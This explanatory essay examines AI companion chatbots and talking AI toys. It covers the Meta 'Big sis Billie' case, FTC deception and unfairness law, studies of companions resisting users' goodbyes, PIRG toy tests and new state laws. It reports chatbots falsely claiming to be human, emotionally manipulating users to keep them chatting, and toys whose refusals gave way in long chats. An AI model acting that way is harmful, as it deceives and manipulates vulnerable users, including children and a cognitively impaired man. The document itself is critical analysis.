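People may have a right to know they are talking to a machine even if knowing doesn't change how they behave. Someone who talks every evening to a program she believes is a man abroad is wronged, even if she enjoys every conversation, because she is sharing her time and secrets on terms she didn't choose. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, said in response to the cooperation experiment that he hoped "we default to a right to know in most situations" (Nature Middle East, 2019). At a minimum, he wanted that right wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

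Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider whether people might give up this right in exchange for better cooperation. They point out that a machine can't ask someone for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. People would instead have to agree in advance to a general policy that allowed some machines to conceal their status. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, so that the jury can't be influenced by who is playing.

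The comparison with a screened orchestra audition is helpful, but it supports only limited concealment. The jury knows there is a screen, and nobody tells them that the violinist is someone else. Similarly, a help desk could tell callers that they may reach either a person or a machine. Callers could then knowingly accept that uncertainty or ask for a person. The comparison does not justify a machine claiming to be human. Orchestras also use the screen to treat musicians fairly, but Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues agree that there is no need to be fair to machines.

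Such an arrangement makes even less sense for a companion. A caller changing a booking may not care who helps her, but in a friendship or romance, who the other party is matters a great deal. Late disclosure is a bad compromise for the same reason. A customer who learns after a sales call that she was talking to a chatbot has lost a few minutes, but someone who learns this about her companion after six months may have arranged part of her life around it.

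A right to know doesn't require constant reminders. It is satisfied if someone has been told clearly, has understood, and can get a truthful answer whenever she asks. An adult could reasonably switch off further notices, much as a patient can decline to hear the details of an illness again.

Experiments can show how much is lost by respecting this right, but they cannot prove that people have it. The loss was considerable in the cooperation game and very large in the sales calls, where the machine benefited from passing as human. It was close to nothing in the British study, where the label did not make the chatbot noticeably less persuasive or likeable. An operator therefore has little to lose by telling users they are talking to a machine if they already know, so one that expects to lose a great deal is probably relying on their not knowing.

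## A Meta chatbot that said it was real, and consumer protection law

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey, packed a bag to visit a woman he had met on Facebook Messenger. He did not know that she was a chatbot run by Meta, Facebook's owner, although his screen showed two notices to that effect. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcript and interviews with the family.

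### What the chatbot told him

Bue, as his friends called him, was 76 and had never regained his full mental focus after a stroke in 2017. He had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening. The chatbot, "Big sis Billie", introduced itself as an older sister and confidante. Meta itself had created the persona, a variant of a character it launched in 2023 with the model Kendall Jenner.

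Bue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo. The chatbot soon began flirting with him, though he never asked for romance. He told it that he had suffered a stroke and was confused. When it said its feelings for him were more than sisterly, he suggested that they meet first, and it claimed to live a 20-minute drive away. He asked repeatedly whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and then gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code.

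On the evening of 25 March he hurried off to catch a train. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

Bue's screen gave him mixed signals about what he was talking to:

- A line at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate. The chatbot's first few texts pushed this line out of view.
- The letters "AI" appeared in small type beneath the chatbot's name.
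- A blue tick appeared next to its profile picture. Meta uses the tick to signal that a profile is authentic.

His daughter thinks he would probably have given up the trip if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Nobody can be sure, since he also ignored his wife and daughter when they begged him to stay. But they suspected a robber and learned about the chatbot only the next day, so nobody had told him plainly that the woman did not exist.

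### Meta's response

Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. It did say the chatbot was not Jenner and did not claim to be her.

Horwitz had also seen Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour, a document of more than 200 pages that Meta confirmed was authentic. It did not bar chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing to meet users. It allowed them to have romantic conversations with children, a provision Meta removed after Reuters asked about it. When the story appeared in August 2025, Meta was still revising the document but had not changed the rules that allowed chatbots to give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults.

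Four months after Bue's death, Meta's personas were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real people, and Big sis Billie suggested a date at an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan.

### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Unfairness and deception are separate tests, and a practice that fails either one is illegal. The FTC set out the test for deception in a policy statement in 1983. It has three elements:

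1. A company makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. If the company targets a particular group, the Commission considers a reasonable member of that group.
3. The matter is material, which the FTC (2016) explains as likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product.

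The Commission does not have to show that anyone suffered an injury, as a legal outline from the advertisers' association ANA (2025) notes. It also doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

The first element is easy to establish in Bue's case, because "I'm REAL" was false in the sense he meant. Meta could reply that an unscripted sentence from a language model is not the company's statement. That argument seems weak because Meta created the persona, ran it and allowed it to make such claims.

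Materiality is also fairly clear. The Commission presumes that explicit claims are material, and whether a woman exists matters a great deal to a man arranging to meet her. The test concerns decisions about a product, which complicates the case because Bue's fatal decision was to take a trip. But he also decided to keep using the chatbot, which is what a company that sells advertising wants its users to do.

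The reasonable consumer element is the hardest to prove. Companies are not liable for every odd misunderstanding, and many adults would have noticed the letters "AI" and taken the flirting as a game. But under the 1983 statement, a practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

The standard for targeted groups would help Bue's family if it applied, but on an ordinary reading it doesn't cover him, because Meta did not aim Big sis Billie at people with failing memories. The example in the statement is a company that markets a cure to terminally ill people, who may be especially ready to believe exaggerated claims.

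However, the Commission wrote that standard when advertisers showed everyone the same advertisement. A chatbot writes each sentence for one person, and this one assured Bue that it was real after he had told it he was confused. The Commission could treat such a conversation as a practice aimed at one person. It would then consider how a reasonable person in his condition would understand "I'm REAL", and such a person would believe it. Operators would then have to notice which users are vulnerable, and they would sometimes get it wrong. An operator could avoid this difficulty by never letting its chatbots claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asks.

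### Whether a label cures a contradicting statement

The Commission judges a practice as a whole, according to the copy of its statement published by ANA (2024). This helps Meta a little, because the labels were true and one of them stayed near the chatbot's name. Someone who carefully read everything on the screen would conclude that a program was pretending to be a woman.

But according to the same statement, accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because people may read only the headline. Bue's case is worse because he asked whether Big sis Billie was real. Suppose a shop posts a notice on its door that some of its watches are copies. A customer points to one and asks whether it is genuine, and the shop assistant says yes. The customer will rely on that answer because it came after the notice and was about the watch he wants to buy. Billie's answer also came after the notice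 at the top of the chat and was specifically about her, and the blue tick supported it.

Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece by Keith Fentonmiller, describes a similar conflict in Truthly, a Catholic chatbot that discloses its religious outlook but also promises to tell users the truth. Fentonmiller thinks consumers might struggle to reconcile the two messages, which would make the disclaimer ineffective under the FTC's own standards. He makes this argument against a new FTC policy, but it counts equally against Meta's labels.

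A label identifying a chatbot as AI can correct a vague impression, such as the one a realistic profile picture gives, but it can't be expected to outweigh a direct, false answer from the chatbot when a user asks whether it is real.

### The test for unfairness

Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994. It also has three elements, and all of them must hold:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
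2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

This test doesn't require a false statement, so it covers the invitation as well as the claim to be real. Death is a substantial injury, but Meta could dispute what caused it, since a 76-year-old man could fall on his way to catch any train. The stronger argument is that injury was likely. If a chatbot gives confused people a made-up address and urges them to come, some will probably get hurt or lost, though one documented death can't show how often that happens.

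Consumers can usually avoid being misled about who they are talking to if they ask. Bue asked several times, and the chatbot's answer that it was real misled him further.

Some adults enjoy flirting with an invented character, but it is hard to see what anyone gains when the character gives a street address to a man who believes she is real. Meta could have prevented this and still allowed flirting for those who wanted it.

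The unfairness test is much less useful against purely emotional harm. In a 1980 statement, the Commission said that emotional effects would not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and it focused on money, health and safety. The test would therefore be hard to apply to the grief of Replika's users in 2023, unless that grief damaged their health.

All of this is an argument about how the tests would apply. Horwitz reported no finding by a court or regulator that Meta had broken the law.

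### Why these tests might suit robots

Woodrow Hartzog, an American law professor, argued in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015) that the FTC was the best agency to protect people who buy and use robots such as household helpers, digital assistants, automated cars and drones. In his view, safe consumer robots depend on what companies communicate, how they design their products and how they organise their work, and the FTC already had experience regulating all three. He also praised the agency's restraint in allowing the internet to grow, generally deferring to industry standards and avoiding sudden changes of policy.

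The Big sis Billie case supports the first part of his argument. The false assurance involved communication, the disappearing notice involved design, and the internal standards were part of how Meta organised its work. The Commission could have examined all three without first deciding whether a chatbot is a robot or whether Bue's relationship with it was genuine.

But such broad tests have no effect until the Commission chooses to use them. MLex (2026) reports that after a change of leadership, the Commission set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that people had used to produce fake reviews, saying that its own complaint had unduly burdened innovation. A company deciding what its companion may say therefore has to guess how future commissioners will judge it, and the restraint that Hartzog admired may mean that nobody acts.

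### Complaints about Replika and about therapist characters

In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), the groups allege that Luka's advertisements promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated scientific research and carried fake testimonials, some with real people's social media handles. They also say that Luka deceives users into unhealthy attachments by making its chatbots seem as human as possible.

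*AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports allegations that Replikas sent users blurred "romantic" images that led to an offer to buy the premium version when clicked. Others allegedly suggested upgrading at especially emotional or sexual moments in a conversation. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

The claims about advertising fit the deception test best, because the Commission can compare an advertisement with the study it cites. The claim about human-like design is harder to prove because most Replika users know they are talking to a chatbot. The groups would have to show that its displays of feeling mislead people about something else, such as whether it cares. The paid upgrades are easier to challenge, since they involve money and the user may not know that the operator chose when to offer them.

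A second complaint, from June 2025, was about characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that present themselves as therapists. 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* reports that these characters claimed to have credentials and to keep conversations confidential. It also reports that the groups behind the complaint considered the companies' controls and disclosures inadequate.

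The Commission was free to ignore the accusations in both complaints. In the same month as the Replika complaint, it referred its own complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department. EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) reports that the Commission's investigation had given it "reason to believe" that Snap was violating the law or about to. That is only a ground for bringing a case, and no court had ruled on it.

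### The Commission's inquiry and its actions in 2026

In September 2025, a month after the Reuters story, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they make, sell and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, but not to Luka. The FTC asked how the companies earn money from engagement, approve characters and use disclosures to inform users.

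The Commission issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders are not accusations. But Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, said that chatbots are "products like any other" and that the Commission should act if later investigations showed that companies had broken the law. The inquiry focuses mainly on children and teenagers rather than adults like Bue, who was vulnerable for other reasons.

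The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex in June 2026 that he expected to publish the results in 2027. He wanted to understand the market before bringing cases, and he intended to rely on existing law on deception, unfairness and false advertising. He said the companies' answers would help show what consumers expect, which the Commission needs to know before it can call a claim false.

In July the Commission proposed a policy on AI systems that developers steer towards aims users don't expect. According to Techdirt, consumers assume that a product sold as helpful gives the most accurate answers it can, so steering it towards another aim is probably deceptive unless the developer clearly discloses that aim. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the Commission was warning companies that alter outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states.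 But the reasoning would apply at least as well to a companion that an operator sells as a caring friend and instructs to prolong conversations.

By the end of September the Commission had also confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarises reports that did not describe the conduct under investigation, so it is unclear whether the investigation covers companionship. The Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

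State officials enforce similar consumer laws and have moved faster against one company, Character.AI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that several states investigated the company and identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. By then the company was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general were asking for safeguards on any sale of its business, which holds people's private conversations.

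### Companions that plead when users say goodbye

Some AI companions pressure users who know they are talking to software. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when users say goodbye. They first checked that people do say goodbye to software. In three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it was higher in longer conversations.

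They then sent 1,200 farewells to six popular apps, 200 to each. GPT-4o played the user for four casual exchanges before the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellness, used none.

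The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies, or 8% of all replies from the five apps, implied that leaving would hurt the companion.

The abstract describes the farewells as real, but no real user was leaving. The study shows how the apps replied to a stranger after a brief chat, and they may respond differently to someone they have talked to for months. It also can't establish that the companies planned the tactics. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters, and some of these may resist goodbyes because their creators wrote them that way. Still, the contrast with Flourish shows that an operator can avoid the behaviour.

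In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. Jessie's reply varied, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
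| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Protests that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the polite goodbye. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, sounds more alarming than the delays in the table because hardly anyone who got the polite reply wrote anything more. The longest delay was under a minute and a half. Participants met Jessie only once, so the cumulative effect on someone who says goodbye to a companion every night is unknown.

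Begging was the least effective tactic, and guilt did not explain why people stayed. They stayed out of curiosity when Jessie hinted at having more to say. Anger made people send more messages but did not keep them chatting longer. Among 250 participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely, apparently because they felt they should be polite to a machine.

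In another experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the companion was needy or coercive. An operator who measures only how long people use the app would miss this.

### Why status disclosure doesn't help at the door

The participants in this experiment had read beforehand that they would be talking to an AI companion. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". People stayed longer anyway, and another notice that Jessie was a machine would have given them no new information.

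Disclosing the purpose of the reply might do more. HBS AI Institute (2026) summarises a finding that curiosity is less likely to keep people engaged when they sense an intention to manipulate them. Similarly, in the British study, a chatbot lost about half its influence after people read that it was there to persuade them. But letting people leave would be simpler and more sensible than having a companion beg them to stay while a banner explains that this is a sales technique.

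The legal tests are hard to apply to these goodbyes. "I need you" is a false claim about an inner state, an example of what Danaher calls superficial state deception, but many users would not take it literally. Under the unfairness test, a lost minute is a small injury, and the user can avoid it by closing the app. The Commission can add up small injuries to many people, which is probably the best legal argument against the practice. Ferguson may be reluctant to make that argument. Chow quotes him as writing in 2024 that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses".

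That is a reasonable worry about a law against sad stories or clingy characters. It is weaker once a user has said they want to leave, because the Commission could then judge what the operator does to stop them without ruling on which emotions a companion may express.

### The case for staying in character

Operators can fairly say that many users choose a fiction and want it to hold. Someone who opens a chat with a vampire would not want to be reminded every few minutes that it is software, and nobody accuses an actor of fraud for saying he is Hamlet. Operators also point to their warnings. A Character.AI spokesperson told Horwitz that the company prominently informs users that its characters are not real people. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects society to find the words to explain why digital companions are valuable.

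Fentonmiller notes that the US Supreme Court gave video games full free-speech protection, and he thinks chatbot design deserves the same. If he is right, a rule forcing every chatbot character to step out of its role could be challenged as unconstitutional, though a false answer that lures someone to an address seems much less like artistic expression.

In *The Ticker Tape*, the legal scholar Phillips describes asking several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. An Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". A character on Kindroid said it had been born human but had travelled through time. One on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", while another on the same service said it wasn't quite human. Pi, a more general assistant, said it was an AI. These are single exchanges, so they show only that such answers still occur.

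Oscar Wilde's answer probably fooled nobody, because people know he is dead. The Nastia chatbot's answer is more troubling, because its character sounded like an ordinary person and nothing in the exchange indicated role-play. Big sis Billie was even more misleading. Bue had typed one letter and hadn't asked for a story, and the supposed story sent him to a real railway station.

The role-play defence therefore depends on the user knowing that it is play. Operators can't always tell, since "Are you real?" may be a line in a scene or a frightened question. When the meaning is unclear, the companion should step out of its role, answer truthfully and offer to carry on. This briefly interrupts the story for a user who was playing, but it could stop a user who was serious from catching a train to meet the companion. Some states now avoid this problem by forbidding companions to claim to be human.

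People who want an unbroken fiction could ask for one in advance and keep a phrase that always gets a true answer, like the safe word couples agree on before acting out risky scenes. Truthful answers have to be the default, because a man in Bue's condition would never have found the setting to turn them on. A goodbye is already a request to end the scene, so a character that keeps begging the user to stay can't be defended as playing along with what the user wants.

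## Talking AI toys for young children

The adults in the goodbye experiment knew Jessie was an AI. Companies now put similar software into soft toys and small robots for children as young as three, who may not understand what an AI is. The best-known tests of these toys come from the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation whose annual toy report has long covered hazards such as lead and choking.

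### The tests of 2025

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, describe how PIRG bought four AI toys:

- Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model.
- Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from Curio for ages 3 to 12, unrelated to the chatbot of the same name.
- Miko 3, a $199 robot on wheels with a face on a screen, for ages 5 to 10.
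- Robot MINI, a $97 plastic robot that could not stay online long enough for a full test.

Adult researchers talked to the toys. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting. They asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, in both short chats and longer ones of ten minutes to an hour. They also told the toys they wanted to leave.

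| Test | Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous objects at home | Refused most questions, but suggested a kitchen drawer for plastic bags | Refused most, but gave likely places for matches and plastic bags | Gave likely places for all of these, and for knives and pills too |
| Adult topics, short chats | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the user to a grown-up | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
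| Adult topics, long chats | Kept refusing | Forgot the conversation after a few prompts at most | Discussed sex explicitly |
| User wants to leave | Sometimes suggested doing something else first | Sometimes urged the user to stay | Said that was OK |

The toys sometimes gave different answers to the same question. The report gives examples of what they can say but no rates, so it doesn't show how likely a child is to hear a particular answer.

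### How Kumma's refusals gave way

When asked where to find knives, Kumma named two likely places in the kitchen and then advised asking an adult. Like the tower robot, it both objected and complied. The advice was of little use because the child already had the answer.

In longer chats, Kumma stopped objecting. In one, the researchers began with a children's cartoon and innocent ideas for a date, then mentioned a single sexual term. The bear explained it and asked what the user might enjoy. In other chats, it brought up sexual themes that the researchers had not mentioned. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions. But children do repeat words they have overheard, and it took little prompting to get these responses.

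OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This makes a talkative toy riskier, because its follow-up questions keep a child chatting and refusals can weaken as the conversation gets longer. Miko 3's poor memory gave it some protection, because it treated each prompt almost as the start of a new conversation, so a topic could not build up gradually.

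### Toys that call themselves friends

All four toys presented themselves as friends. Kumma's opening line called it "your best AI friend", Grok was a "cheeky rocket buddy", and a card in Miko 3's box began "Dear best buddy". Robot MINI was able to produce only one line, which also included the word "buddy".

The researchers did not set out to test whether a toy would say it was alive. The closest they came was asking Miko 3 whether God was real. It replied that this was "a human thing", which implied that it was not human itself. But it still claimed to have feelings. When a researcher asked how it would feel if he or she left, it said it would feel very sad.

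Miko 3 also discouraged people from leaving more than the other toys did. When a researcher asked to leave, it looked scared, put its hands to its face and suggested another activity. When one said, "I want to play with my friends," it started a nursery rhyme video. That may have been a mistake rather than a tactic, since the robot sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a violent video game. Either way, a child who asked to go and play would get a video instead. A four-year-old may also believe that she has hurt the robot by asking to leave, where an adult might only be annoyed.

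### Kumma's withdrawal and the tests of 2026

A day after the report appeared, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, according to a December 2025 news story, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund told its supporters that FoloToy had temporarily stopped selling all its AI toys. By December the Kumma bear was on sale again, and PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks. OpenAI's suspension could not have solved the whole problem, because Kumma had given its most detailed match-lighting instructions while running a model from another company, Mistral.

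In November 2026 PIRG published tests of seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. But GoLabs' AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny discussed sex explicitly and suggested where in a home to look for knives and other hazards, and their filters weakened as the chats went on. The bunny had also failed the year before, and Alilo had then promised a rigorous review.

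*Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) adds that PIRG found the new Miko 3 "much less clingy", with an option to switch the chatbot off entirely. However, it had become less clear which AI model Kumma was using. Public criticism evidently improved some toys, but parents could not have identified them from the packaging.

### What children believe about robots

Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, claims in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) that young children can't tell what is real from what is manufactured. Developmental research suggests that they understand more than this, but not enough to make it easy to explain to them that a toy is a machine.

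Jipson and Gelman (2007), in *Robots and Rodents*, asked three-, four- and five-year-olds about living and non-living things, including a robot dog. The children tended to deny that the robot dog had biological properties, but were more willing to say it had thoughts and feelings. A four-year-old may therefore know that a robot isn't alive and still think it can be sad.

What children say about a toy can also differ from how they treat it. For *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2006) gave 80 children, aged about three to six, a session with both Sony's robot dog AIBO and a stuffed dog. The children reasoned about the two in similar ways, but they were warier of AIBO and more often tried to get it to respond. They more often handled the stuffed dog roughly or brought it to life themselves in play. According to The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge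 parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, the paediatric surgeon Dana Suskind fears that an AI toy takes over this imaginative work, and says nobody yet knows the consequences.

Children become less inclined to see minds in machines as they grow older, but the change is slow. In *The Minds of Machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's Alexa, a robot vacuum cleaner and the Nao robot from the tower experiment. The children attributed some human-like qualities to all three, and younger children attributed more.

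Even teenagers may think that a robot has feelings. In a study by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that a hidden person controlled. An experimenter then put Robovie in a closet, despite its objections. Most of the children believed that Robovie had feelings, could be their friend and could be trusted with secrets. The 15-year-olds believed this less than the younger children did, but more than half still saw the robot as a social being with a mind. The children generally thought it acceptable to buy and sell Robovie, though, so they had not simply mistaken it for a person.

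These studies used older machines. Children who grow up with chatbots may learn sooner what chatbots are, but they may also find a toy that answers any question more convincing than AIBO was.

### What "I am a machine" tells a four-year-old

An adult who hears that a companion is a machine can infer that it won't be lonely when she leaves, that a company decided how it behaves, and that someone may store what she says. A four-year-old has little of the knowledge needed to draw these conclusions. Unlike some care home residents with dementia, who forget that Paro is a robot, a child may remember that her toy is a robot but think that robots talk, get sad and like her.

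Telling a child "I don't get sad when you go" would be more informative than telling her "I'm a machine", because it addresses the mistaken belief that might keep her from leaving. The toy's behaviour would have to match, since a child is likely to believe a frightened face over a sentence. It would also be useful for the toy to say "Grown-ups can read what you tell me." Most of the children who met Robovie thought they could trust it with secrets, but Curio stores transcripts of a child's conversations for 90 days and shows them to parents.

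Researchers could test sentences such as "I am a machine" by having a toy say different ones to different groups of four-year-olds, then asking the children whether the toy minds being alone in a cupboard and who else might learn a secret they tell it. If "I am a machine" changed none of the answers, a law requiring toys to say it would do little for children of that age.

### The makers' case

Makers present AI toys as an educational alternative to screens. Giella reports that Miko also promises to help children express their feelings and build confidence. Curio says it has "meticulously designed" its safeguards, and it encourages parents to monitor conversations.

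The educational claim has some support. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved results in English lessons for primary school children who spoke another language. But a tool that teaches a specific lesson is different from a toy bear that will talk about anything and calls itself a best friend. PIRG's R.J. Cross told Newsweek that there could be room for toys that are really educational tools.

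The social benefits are more speculative. A shy child might gain confidence by practising conversation with a toy that never laughs at her. But Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) warns, in its discussion of attachment, that she might then find it harder to interact with other children. Murray and colleagues say it is too early for long-term studies, so there is little evidence for either effect.

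### Telling the parents

Parents decide whether to buy the toy, and they can understand a disclosure that their child cannot. They already know it is a machine, but they need to know which model it runs on, what it records, what it will refuse to discuss and whether it will encourage a child to keep playing.

In 2025, parents got little reliable information about what AI toys did with data or how long children used them. FoloToy did not disclose how long it kept data. Miko's app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when researchers had used the robot for over an hour, and the time limit included in a paid subscription did not apply to the robot. In the 2026 tests, the Ropet Kamomo robot pet took photos of a researcher in a mode that was supposed to prevent this. This is what Danaher calls hidden state deception, and it would have deceived parents as well as the child.

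Accurate disclosure would help parents choose, but it can't replace safeguards in the toy. Few parents will read every transcript, and those who do will learn about a bad answer only after their child has heard it.

### Showing that a toy is a machine

A toy's behavior can also help a child understand that it is a machine. Kumma recorded only while someone held down a button in its paw. PIRG considered this the safest way for a toy to listen, and it also lets a child see that the bear works like a walkie-talkie. Grok listened whenever it was on and sometimes joined in conversations nearby. A toy could also have a plastic body, forget each conversation, and end play with a simple goodbye.

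This might not be enough, since children thought Robovie had feelings even though it looked like a machine. But these features would help even if they didn't change what a child believes about the toy's mind, because a toy that never acts hurt doesn't make her feel guilty.

### Fixed refusals

An adult may reasonably override a refusal that protects only himself, but a four-year-old who wants matches can't accept the risk of fire for herself or her family. A toy should therefore refuse to help her get them, however often she asks.

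The surest way to prevent unsafe replies is to limit what a toy can say. Mattel's Hello Barbie of 2015 chose from thousands of prewritten lines, so it could not improvise instructions for lighting a match. Mattel later withdrew it over privacy and hacking concerns. A maker that wants freer conversation could check every reply with a separate filter that ignores the earlier chat, which should make the safeguards less likely to weaken over a long conversation. Kumma's improvement shows that a toy can be made safer, though one good set of tests doesn't guarantee that it will always be safe.

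Refusing every unpleasant subject can also leave a child without help. If a child tells a toy that someone is hurting her, the toy should tell her to speak to an adult she trusts, not just suggest a game. It should mention people outside the home, since the danger may be inside it. None of the toys tested in 2025 could alert parents when a worrying subject came up.

### Keeping the toys from children

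Common Sense Media tested Miko 3 and two other toys and rated the risk unacceptable. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports the group's advice that children under five should not have AI toys and that parents of those aged 6 to 13 should use "extreme caution". Sesame Workshop has said it will not make AI versions of its characters because an AI-powered Elmo might compete with a child's bond with adults.

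California is one of two states that have gone further. Its SB 867, signed by the governor on 10 September 2026, bans making or selling toys with companion chatbots until 1 January 2031. The ban starts on 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026). The text published by GovBuddy covers physical products "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play by children under 16". The word "marketed" matters because, according to Daily Voice, many Amazon listings promoted toys for three-year-olds while giving the age range as 16 to 18.

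New York's governor signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys on 24 November. The ban takes effect on 22 February 2027 and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that a member of Congress has introduced a federal bill and that a Maryland bill failed.

The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, opposes such bans and prefers further study. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) argues that California will know as little in 2031 as it does now, and that FoloToy's response to PIRG shows the value of scrutiny. The first point is serious, because it is hard to study how children live with toys that nobody may sell. The March version of New York's bill, *S. 9408* (New York State Senate, 2026), partly addressed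 this problem by ordering a report on the toys' risks and benefits within four years. The second point is weaker, because Alilo faced the same scrutiny and its bunny failed again.

Retailers can act faster than legislatures. On 23 November more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon at first replied that it required sellers to obey the law. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that ten days later the company was removing many AI toys and introducing stricter checks.

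A pause on talking AI toys makes most sense for children under about six. They are the least able to make use of being told that a toy is a machine, and they lose little by playing with a toy that doesn't talk. A pause is harder to justify for a 15-year-old, who in California can still talk to a chatbot on a phone, within time limits. The governor signed those limits into law on the same day as the toy ban.

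## The laws that now require disclosure and some refusals

Laws on companion chatbots, such as California's time limits for teenagers, are spreading rapidly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states in 2026. The state laws passed so far require companions to disclose that they are AI. Most also require them to refuse certain requests, chiefly those about self-harm and, with minors, sex.

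### Three state laws compared

New York acted first, with a law that took effect in November 2025 and is reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has applied since January 2026. The Washington State Legislature passed *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), or HB 2225, by large majorities in March 2026. The governor signed it that month, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

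| | New York (2025) | California (SB 243) | Washington (HB 2225) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Which systems | AI that simulates a lasting human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue | AI that converses in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship | AI that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship |
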